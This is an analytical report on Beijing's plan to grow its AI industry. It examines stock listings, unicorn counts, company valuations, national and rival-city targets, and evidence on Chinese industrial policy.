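The Beijing Stock Exchange is a national market, so companies listed there need not be based in Beijing. Wuxin, a maker of tunnelling machinery from Hunan province, was one of the first companies to list. The exchange had 339 companies in September 2026, according to Beijing Daily. Paratera, a computing company in Beijing's Haidian district, raised 290 million yuan there in 2023. Companies on the exchange have raised about 200 million yuan each on average. Zhipu lost more than that in an average month of 2024, so the exchange suits smaller firms better than large-model developers.

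### The steps, and what a city can do about them

To list on the mainland, a company first hires an investment bank as its sponsor. The bank registers a period of "listing guidance" with the local office of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and prepares the company's managers and accounts for public ownership. The company then applies to the exchange, whose staff question it about its finances, technology and shareholders. If the exchange's listing committee approves, the CSRC registers the share offering, and the company can sell its shares.

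In Hong Kong, the exchange and the local securities regulator ask similar questions before a listing hearing. Technology companies may keep their first application confidential. A mainland company must also file its plans with the China Securities Regulatory Commission. *2026年上半年境内企业赴境外上市小结* (Wang Xikang, Zhang Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82 mainland companies listed in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026, and that the median company raised HK$1.22 billion.

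Denglin, a chip designer from Suzhou in eastern China, passed its Hong Kong listing hearing under Chapter 18C in October 2026 despite losing 281 million yuan on revenue of 171 million in 2025, according to Beijing Business Today's *登临科技通过聆讯 赴港上市提速* (2026). Its revenue is now growing fast, but five customers accounted for 90 percent of it in the first four months of 2026.

A city government can find candidates for listing early, train their managers and introduce them to banks and exchanges, but it cannot approve a listing or lower the listing requirements. It can also speed up the paperwork it controls, such as certificates that a company has paid its taxes or approvals for changes in a state-owned shareholding. Beijing's E-Town district keeps a list of more than 700 potential candidates, almost 50 of which have reached a key stage of preparation (Liu Yulong and Wang Yangang, *11天内2家企业登陆港股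 北京经开区上市企业扩容至66家*, 2026). The city also held events on listing in Hong Kong for AI and biomedical companies (Beijing Youth Daily, *北京港股上市企业已超240家*, 2026).

City contracts and vouchers can help a company reach the revenue threshold for listing. But the exchange will ask how long that income is likely to last, and investors may pay less for a company that depends on one government.

### Beijing's AI listings since the plan

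Since 5 January 2026, at least six Beijing companies that fit a broad definition of AI have listed or were due to list, all in Hong Kong.

| Company and main business | Date in 2026 | Money raised | Revenue (million yuan) | Loss (million yuan) | Last reported market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, AI models | 8 January | HK$4.3 billion | 312 (2024) | Almost 3,000 (2024) | HK$1.07 trillion (22 June) |
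| Haizhi, software to reduce false AI answers | By 10 October | – | – | – | – |
| Zhongke Wenge, AI for business decisions | 26 June (planned) | HK$827 million after costs | 405 (2025) | – | HK$10.5 billion (at the offer price) |
| Haiguang Xinzheng, optical links for data centres | Between June and October | – | 1,221 (2025) | Loss-making | – |
| Benmo, robots and their motors | 29 September | HK$1.08 billion | 282 (2025) | – | – |
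| Eswin Computing, chips for smart devices | 9 October | About HK$2.4 billion | 2,431 (2025) | 1,516 (2025) | HK$35.2 billion (9 October) |

At the pace of six listings in eleven months, the city would reach about 13 in two years, comfortably above its target. But only Zhipu, Haizhi and Zhongke Wenge mainly sell AI models or software, and counting only companies like these would give six or seven in two years. Eswin makes chips for displays and other ways of interacting with devices, and Beijing Daily's *创业老将王东升，又收获一个IPO* (2026) describes Eswin first as a maker of chips based on RISC-V, an open set of chip instructions. The city has not explained how much AI a company must sell to count toward the target.

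Zhipu may not count as a new listing. A week after the plan's launch, Wang gave a list of strengths, attributed to the Development and Reform Commission, that already included China's first listed large-model company, presumably Zhipu. If the city also counted Zhipu among the nearly 60 listed companies it started with, only five of the six in the table are new.

Moore Threads is certainly in the starting figure because it listed on the STAR Market in December 2025, raising 8 billion yuan. It now also plans to list in Hong Kong, according to The Next Web's *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%*, and Zhipu wants to issue shares in Shanghai. These second listings would raise money but would not add to the city's count unless it counts share offerings rather than companies.

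In July 2026 Lin Jianhua said that as many AI companies had newly listed in the first half of the year as in all of 2025, according to East Money's *北京：今年上半年人工智能领域融资规模超950亿元* (2026). Lin gave neither number, but Beijing News reported that 11 Beijing companies from all industries had listed on the mainland or in Hong Kong in 2026 as of 22 June. Unless many more followed in the last week of June, the AI total for the half-year was probably no higher than about a dozen.

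The autumn listings of Benmo and Eswin would have brought the city to ten if the AI total for the first half was eight or more, but only about halfway there if it was three or four. Beijing Youth Daily reported that 14 Beijing companies had listed in Hong Kong by early November, but that figure doesn't show whether the city reached ten, because it covers all industries and may include companies that already had shares on a mainland exchange.

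The most likely large addition is Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company. It filed confidentially in Hong Kong in January 2026 and began STAR Market listing guidance on 7 May, according to TrendForce's *Baidu Chip Unit Kunlunxin Reportedly Launches STAR Market IPO Process* (2026). It does not appear to have listed by early December. Its listing would add one to the city's count, but public investors could already own part of the business through Baidu, which is listed and owned almost 58 percent of Kunlunxin.

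Moonshot AI and the robot maker Galbot do not appear to have listed either. The city could reach its target without them, since E-Town alone had eight new listed companies by October. But those eight included a sports medicine company and a logistics firm, and the district's long list of candidates covers many industries.

### How people count unicorns

A unicorn's value normally comes from its latest funding round. If an investor pays 50 million dollars for 5 percent of a company, the whole company is worth 1 billion dollars on paper, although nobody has offered to buy the other 95 percent at that price. New investors often have the right to get their money back before the founders do. That makes their shares more valuable than the founders', but the calculation gives every share the same value.

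There is no official global register of unicorns, so research firms compile their own lists from announced funding rounds, press reports and information from companies. The Hurun Report accepts companies founded since 2000, while Greatwall Strategy Consultants, a Beijing firm, has used an age limit of about ten years. ByteDance, founded in 2012, can therefore be among the world's largest unicorns on Hurun's list but absent from Greatwall's.

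Compilers also have to decide whether a subsidiary such as Kunlunxin is a separate company, where a company with several offices is based, how long an old valuation remains valid and, for a list of AI unicorns, what counts as AI. The exchange rate also affects the count. A billion dollars was worth about 7 billion yuan in January 2026 and 6.7 billion in December, so a company valued at 6.8 billion yuan could become a unicorn without any new investment.

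In June the city's science and technology commission repeated January's figure of about 40 AI unicorns. It said they made up more than half of China's total and that Beijing had more unicorns in AI than in any other industry, according to Beijing Youth Daily. The city does not appear to have named the companies or explained its definition.

In July the hosts of the city's AI contest gave the number of unicorns as 40, Beijing Daily reported. The count was probably from 2025, because the hosts also repeated that year's figure for the size of the industry, so it probably does not mean that the city made no progress in six months. If it was a new count, about as many companies must have joined the list as left it.

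### New unicorns or a larger total

Because each unicorn that lists leaves the unicorn count, the plan's targets partly work against each other. The change over two years is:

unicorns at the end = unicorns at the start + new unicorns − unicorns that list − other departures

Suppose Beijing starts with 40 unicorns and gains 20, while ten list and so no longer count as unicorns. It ends with 50. If another five merge, move away or fall below a billion dollars in value, it ends with 45. For a net rise of 20, to 60 unicorns, the city would need 30 new ones in the first case and 35 in the second.

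The Chinese wording suggests that the targets count additions rather than net increases. The word for "newly added" comes before the ten listed companies and the 20 unicorns, and applies naturally to both. This is also the more sensible reading, because under a net target each unicorn that went public would reduce the unicorn count. But it allows the city to count a company towards both targets if it becomes a unicorn in 2026 and lists in 2027. A company would also still count as a new unicorn if its value fell below a billion dollars a month later.

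There should be enough money for 20 new unicorns. If each sold 5 percent of its shares for 50 million dollars, together they would raise 1 billion dollars, or about 7 billion yuan. That is a small fraction of the 95 billion yuan the city reported for the first half of 2026. State funds can also take part in these funding rounds, so the city can influence the valuations it later counts. It is harder to find 20 more companies that investors believe could be worth 1 billion dollars each.

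### What a share price says about output

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. It reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, while the trillion-yuan target is for one year's revenue. The table compares market value with annual revenue for three of the new companies, converted at 0.86 yuan per Hong Kong dollar.

| Company | Market value (billion yuan) | Annual revenue (billion yuan) | Value divided by revenue |
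|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 22 June | About 920 | 0.31 (2024) | Almost 3,000 |
| Zhongke Wenge, at the offer price | About 9 | 0.41 (2025) | About 22 |
| Eswin Computing, 9 October | About 30 | 2.43 (2025) | About 12 |

Investors valued Zhipu at about 30 times Eswin's value, although Eswin had almost eight times Zhipu's revenue. Zhipu's revenue has probably grown a lot since 2024, but even a tenfold increase would leave its June value at almost 300 times its revenue.

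In June, Zhipu was worth about twice the 2025 revenue of Beijing's core AI industry. It was also worth more than the 339 companies on the Beijing Stock Exchange combined, which were worth about 850 billion yuan. Those companies had revenue of 139 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

Zhipu's shares opened in January at 3.27 percent above the offer price, valuing the company at just over HK$52.8 billion, according to Beijing Daily. By late June the shares had gained 2,000 percent, The Business Times reported in *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026). *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reported that the company's GLM-5.2 model had just ranked second in the world among AI models for building websites, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *Zhipu share sale* (2026), Dina asked whether the company could justify a valuation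 of $128 billion.

The small number of shares on sale probably magnified the rise. Zhipu sold only about 8 percent of its shares in January, and a lock-up agreement prevented some earlier investors from selling until 8 July. Market value is the latest trading price multiplied by the total number of shares, so a high price paid for a few shares also raises the value of those that nobody can sell.

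The company used its high share price to seek HK$31.4 billion from a new share sale on 9 July, more than seven times what it had raised in January, according to Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. If the sale succeeded, it would give the company money for chips and researchers, whatever its revenue at the time.

By November, Zhipu had probably lost more than half of its June value. Zhipu's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026) shows that it had by then issued bonds worth 20.14 billion yuan, which investors can exchange for shares at HK$892.5 each. That price would value the company, which has about 488 million shares, at HK$435 billion, and companies usually set it above the market price on the day they sell the bonds. If the shares stay below HK$892.5 until the bonds fall due in 2027, investors will want their money back, which is about 65 times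 Zhipu's 2024 revenue.

Zhipu's shares still move sharply from day to day. They fell by more than 11 percent at one point on 25 November and rose by more than 20 percent two days later, according to headlines collected with Securities Times' *港股智谱涨超12%*. National Business Daily's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) reported that they were up another 20 percent by mid-morning on 4 December.

Moore Threads is a better example of growing output. Its revenue more than tripled to 1.5 billion yuan in 2025 and reached 1.74 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Its loss in that half-year shrank to 11.6 million yuan, from 271 million a year earlier. Its shares, however, made most of their gain before this growth. They began trading at more than five times the offer price, and the later rise of "more than 420%" would also put them at just over five times that price, if The Next Web measured it from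 there.

The listed companies' accounts are more useful than their share prices for judging the trillion-yuan target. The five companies with revenue figures in the listings table had combined revenue of about 4.7 billion yuan, or 1 percent of the city's AI industry total for 2025. If all five grew tenfold, they would add about 42 billion yuan, less than 8 percent of the 550 billion yuan of growth the plan requires. The industry could therefore remain far from a trillion yuan even if ten new listings were a success for Beijing's investors.

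Listing makes that revenue easier to check. Auditors examine the accounts, and a prospectus shows how much a company sells, who its customers are and how much it loses. Haiguang Xinzheng, for example, owes much of its growth to AI data centres abroad, according to Jinri Redian. If the city named the listed companies in its AI total and disclosed what share of their revenue it counts, outsiders could check at least that part of the 450 billion yuan.

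A company's valuation can also affect its revenue, as in the case of Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit. In December 2025 it was worth close to HK$23 billion (The Standard, *Baidus Kunlunxin valued at close to 23 billion eyes Hong Kong IPO*). By June 2026 it was aiming for US$50 billion, about 17 times as much, and had asked investors in its planned listing to commit to buying its chips, according to *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such purchases would count as revenue for a Beijing company, and higher revenue would help justify the higher share price. Some buyers may need the chips anyway, but others may buy them mainly to get the shares, and those sales could disappear after the listing.

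## National policy, rival cities and the record of such targets

In 2017 China's central government set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the country's core AI industry by 2030. Beijing's city government now wants to reach the same figure in the city alone, two or three years sooner.

### What the national plans ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the 2017 target in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives separate figures for the core industry and related industries. The last column of the table shows CAICT's later estimates.

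| Year | Target for the core industry (billion yuan) | Target for related industries (billion yuan) | Estimated size of the core (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 | Over 1,000 | About 300 |
| 2025 | Over 400 | Over 5,000 | Over 1,200 |
| 2030 | Over 1,000 | Over 10,000 | – |

China passed its 2030 target for the size of its AI industry five years early. In 2025, Beijing alone reported an AI industry larger than the State Council's target for the whole country that year.

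The targets were cautious, requiring growth of only 20 to 22 percent a year from 2020, and planners in 2017 could hardly have foreseen the demand for chatbots. A wider definition of the industry probably also explains part of the overshoot. In 2024 Chinese state media put the core industry at 578 billion yuan for 2023, while CAICT's more recent figures imply about 730 billion for the same year, a quarter more.

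The State Council's next major AI policy, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), usually called the "AI+" opinions, has no target in yuan and calls only for "rapid growth" in the core industry. Its numerical goals are for the uptake of AI agents, new smart devices and similar products, which should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The document does not specify whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices.

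Uptake and revenue don't always rise together. A hospital that runs a free open model on its own computers adds to uptake but may add nothing to the sales of Beijing's model developers. If the central government mainly wants AI to make the rest of the economy more productive, uptake is the better measure, as long as it is defined.

The January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing also sets targets for the number of uses and products. Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026) lists three to five general-purpose models deeply integrated into factories, 100 industrial datasets, 500 typical applications and two or three globally influential companies. Beijing's 2024 "AI+" plan had similar numbers. National and city officials seem to choose such figures partly because they are round and easy to remember.

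The main indicator closest to Beijing's target in the national five-year plan to 2030 covers the core industries of the whole digital economy. Their value added is meant to rise from just over 10.5 percent of GDP to 12.5 percent, according to SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up*. Because the indicator measures value added, companies cannot raise it just by selling more to each other, as they can with Beijing's total.

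### How a national direction becomes a city's number

The central government usually sets a direction, and ministries, provinces, cities and districts then write more detailed plans. After the 2017 plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year plan with concrete benchmarks for progress, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). In May 2018 the eastern province of Jiangsu published its own AI measures, which cite both plans as their basis.

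Beijing also repeats the 90 percent uptake goal in *北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划*, its plan for modern industry up to 2030. Chongqing, a large city in the south-west, does the same in *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The two cities have very different economies, so they evidently took the figure from the State Council instead of working out what each could achieve. Chongqing also set its own target of a core AI industry of more than 250 billion yuan by 2030.

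Beijing's districts also make their own AI plans. In 2026 a drafting note for the new plan of Shijingshan, a district in the west of the city, described AI as the central field of industrial competition among China's regions. The district promised to develop distinctive strengths, including AI for culture.

Officials have career reasons to set high targets and meet them. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that, from 1979 to 1995, provincial leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu, Weng and Zhou, 2019) found that growth targets tend to be higher at each lower level of government, as officials try to outdo the target set above them.

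Officials' careers depend only partly on economic results. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) found no evidence that growth helped officials rise within the party's Central Committee, but found that connections to senior leaders did. None of these studies covers AI targets, so it is uncertain how much a trillion-yuan AI industry would help a Beijing official's career.

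The formal rules put little pressure on anyone to reach that figure. The city's five-year outline has 29 main indicators, 11 binding and 18 expected. The binding ones include limits on water use, building land and population, and targets for clean air and safe food. The size of the AI industry is not among the 29. In the city's plan for modern industry, 15 of 16 indicators are expected, and the only binding one concerns carbon emissions.

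The central government also relies less on binding targets than it used to. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, counts 21 indicators in the new national plan, of which less than 40 percent are binding. The plan for 2016 to 2020 had 33, and almost 60 percent were binding.

Officials do have to answer for carrying out the work. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's draft of the 2023 city plan put a vice-mayor in charge of an AI task force, with a yearly work plan and checks on each task.

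### What Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou aim for

Beijing's main rivals have chosen targets that suit their own industries, which makes them hard to compare.

| City | Main strengths | Examples of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Research, foundation models | Core AI industry of 1 trillion yuan in about two years |
| Shanghai | Chips, finance, healthcare | 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by the end of 2025; an embodied AI industry of 50 billion yuan by 2027 |
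| Shenzhen | Electronics, drones, robots | AI device industry of 800 billion to 1 trillion yuan in 2026 |
| Hangzhou | Cloud computing, e-commerce, private model developers | 15 percent of industrial policy funds for advanced industries |

Shenzhen could reach a trillion yuan before Beijing because Shenzhen's target covers devices with AI functions, such as phones, computers and glasses. If one of these phones sells for 5,000 yuan, the whole price may count toward the target, although the buyer would have paid most of it for a phone without AI.

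Shanghai's computing target was well above the 60,000 petaflops that Beijing had at the end of 2025, although the two cities may rate their chips at different numerical precisions. Kong and Li describe Shanghai's chip supply chain as the most complete in China, running from design and materials to manufacturing and packaging.

Hangzhou's best-known promise is its mayor's pledge in early 2025 to direct 15 percent of existing industrial policy funds to "new quality productive forces", the official term for advanced industries, including AI. The city controls this money, so it can keep the promise whether or not companies succeed. DeepSeek, Hangzhou's most famous AI developer, grew out of a private hedge fund.

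Beijing still leads in research and in large AI companies. Using a commercial database, Kong and Li counted 93 AI headquarters in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, 41 in the region around Shanghai and Hangzhou, and 29 around Shenzhen and Guangzhou. Official counts are far broader and include thousands of smaller firms. Pan Pengdan told Wang that Beijing's advantage was having every layer of the industry in one place, along with demanding customers in many fields.

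The cities differ much less in how they support young companies than in their strengths. The Paper reported that two Shanghai districts give start-ups separate vouchers for computing, models and data, worth up to 1 million yuan each. Shanghai also has an AI fund of 22.5 billion yuan, more than twice the size of Beijing's. Start-ups can compare offers, so some of the public money may only affect which city they choose.

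### How Beijing's last set of targets turned out

Beijing's 2023 to 2025 plan is the best available test of how the city treats its own targets. Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023) confirms that the first two targets in the table match those the city issued. The other targets come from the commission's consultation draft, so the final versions may differ.

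| Target for 2025 | Reported outcome | Same measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Core industry of 300 billion yuan | Over 450 billion | Probably, but the city has not published its list of companies |
| Growth of more than 10 percent a year | About 29 percent in 2025 | Probably |
| Related industries above 1 trillion yuan | Missing from the city's main list of results | – |
| 5 to 10 new unicorns | About 40 in total | No, a total instead of additions |
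| More than 10,000 high-level scholars | 15,000 "AI scholars" | Unclear |
| AI chips "basically" under Chinese control | High-performance computing still scarce in July 2026 | No agreed measure |

The city had already passed its revenue target in 2024, a success even if the definition widened somewhat. But beating a goal of 10 percent annual growth is weak evidence that the industry can grow 49 percent a year, as the 2026 plan requires.

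The city did much worse on its chip target. In 2023 the commission wanted computing chips to be basically free of foreign control by 2025. The 2026 plan again sets a goal of "basic" self-sufficiency, with a deadline about two years after the original one. The city did better on the targets that market demand could meet than on the one that required a technical breakthrough.

A city can report faster growth in its AI industry by changing what it counts. Beijing had 1,048 AI companies in October 2022, or 29 percent of the national total, according to China Daily's *Beijing leads the country in AI technological innovation*, which implies about 3,600 companies across China. By 2025 Beijing reported more than 2,500, while the national count was about 5,300. If these figures were comparable, Beijing would account for 86 percent of the AI companies China added in three years. The city probably began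 to count more kinds of company.

The follow-up plan for 2024 and 2025 is even harder to assess. Wang quotes results from the Development and Reform Commission on company numbers, unicorns and app users, but not on the industry models and success stories that the plan called for. China Daily reported 183 registered models in late 2025, but registration does not show how good a model is.

### Duplicated investment and inflated figures

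China's leaders have criticised the kind of rivalry that AI targets encourage. At a conference on cities in July 2025, President Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, the *People's Daily* reported. In August, Zhang Kailin, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, warned local governments against all rushing into AI. At the annual economic conference in December, Xi attacked inflated growth figures and reckless projects, and called for officials to be held responsible for them.

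The national five-year plan of 2026 says that "the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand is acute", according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Beijing's own outline lists insufficient demand among the city's weaknesses. Both passages are about the economy in general, but weak demand could also leave AI companies short of customers.

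Data centres are the clearest example of duplicated investment. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that local governments and companies had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. It cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. In July 2025 Reuters reported that some centres were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity and described plans for a national network to sell the surplus.

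This glut is compatible with the shortage that Beijing's officials reported a year later. Many of the idle centres had older chips, slow networks or remote sites, so a developer training a large model could not use them. Demand also grew quickly, with Doubao's token use rising more than tenfold in the year to June 2026. Some machines that stood idle in early 2025 may since have been used to run finished models. The 80 percent figure is therefore evidence of poor planning in 2023 and 2024, but it is not a reliable estimate for late 2026.

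Local governments have also inflated statistics before. In January 2018 Binhai New Area, a development zone in Tianjin, cut its 2016 GDP from just over 1 trillion yuan to 665 billion. Officials had included the output of companies registered there that did business elsewhere. Beijing's AI total could similarly overstate activity in the city if it includes work that the city's companies do in other provinces.

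The problem went well beyond one zone. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) checked local figures against data that are harder to falsify, such as tax records, and estimated that official statistics overstated China's growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. There is no public evidence that Beijing has falsified its AI figures, but a city that both sets a target and measures the result has a conflict of interest.

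### The case for rivalry between cities

Supporters of competition between cities can point to solar panels. Many Chinese cities backed their own manufacturers in the 2000s and 2010s, and critics complained of waste and overcapacity. Yet by 2022, according to the International Energy Agency, China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of production, and panels had become far cheaper.

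In *Ray of Hope? China and the Rise of Solar Energy*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2023) tested whether city policies contributed to the growth of China's solar industry by comparing cities that introduced solar subsidies with similar cities that did not. Subsidies for production and innovation increased local output and patents, while subsidies for installing panels did much less for local industry. These findings are unusually relevant to Beijing's AI plan because it is also a city policy.

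Rivalry between cities also gives companies a second chance at funding. In 2020 the electric car maker NIO was close to running out of money when the government of Hefei, in eastern China, and its partners agreed to invest 7 billion yuan. NIO survived and moved its China headquarters there. If one national committee had decided which companies to fund, a single rejection might have finished NIO. Other cities backed car makers that failed, but those cases are less well known.

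China's solar industry succeeded, but manufacturers built so much capacity that prices collapsed, and several of the largest lost billions of yuan in 2024. Buyers of solar panels gained more than the shareholders and local governments that had paid for the factories. If the same happened in AI, Beijing could help create an excellent industry whose low prices kept it far below a trillion yuan.

### Whether industrial policy raises output or productivity

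The most detailed study of a single Chinese industry, *China's Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2019), covers shipbuilding. It uses data on shipyards and ship prices to estimate how much government support lowered the yards' costs between 2006 and 2013, then uses a model of the world market to simulate what would have happened without the support.

China's shipbuilding policy greatly increased output. Investment rose by 140 percent, 143 firms entered the industry instead of the 64 expected without the policy, and China's share of the world market grew by more than 40 percent. But about 70 percent of the expansion was business taken from shipbuilders in other countries. For every 100 yuan of support, Chinese shipbuilders' long-term profits rose by only about 18 yuan. Subsidies for new entrants were the most wasteful kind because they drew in small, inefficient yards. These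 estimates depend on the model, since nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the policy.

Studies of productivity are less encouraging. In *Picking Winners?* (2022), Branstetter, Li and Ren examined subsidies to manufacturers listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. They found little evidence that the government favoured more productive firms, or that subsidies made firms more productive afterwards, even when the money was meant for research. Subsidies were associated with higher employment. The study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial, because governments may have given more to firms already heading for trouble, which would make the subsidies look less effective than they were.

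Competition seems to affect how well subsidies work. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) followed medium-sized and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. Subsidies and tax breaks were associated with faster productivity growth when they went to competitive industries or were spread across many firms. In shipbuilding, by contrast, support for many new firms was wasteful. The two results are compatible if governments do best by supporting several capable competitors without paying weak ones to enter.

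*Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, estimates that China spends about 4 percent of GDP a year on subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries. It also estimates that this support lowers economy-wide productivity by about 1.2 percent by drawing workers and capital into less productive uses. The productivity estimate leaves out some possible long-term benefits, such as new technology that spreads between industries.

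Those benefits could be larger for AI than for ships, because a developer such as Moonshot AI can publish a model that thousands of companies then use and improve. A study of the developer's profits would leave out most of that gain. Research on state investment funds, which does cover AI companies, is also more favourable than the research on subsidies.

In other ways AI is a riskier investment. A shipyard can work for decades, while an AI chip may be out of date in five years, so an idle data centre loses value much faster than an idle shipyard. Beijing also supports very many firms through vouchers, cheap premises and data awards, much as local governments once supported new shipyards. The city could reduce this risk by giving more of its support to companies that already have paying customers.

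When Chinese governments subsidised shipbuilding, yards could buy more steel and hire more workers. In 2026, however, AI companies in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen are competing for a limited number of advanced chips, so one city's subsidies may mostly help its companies outbid those in another.
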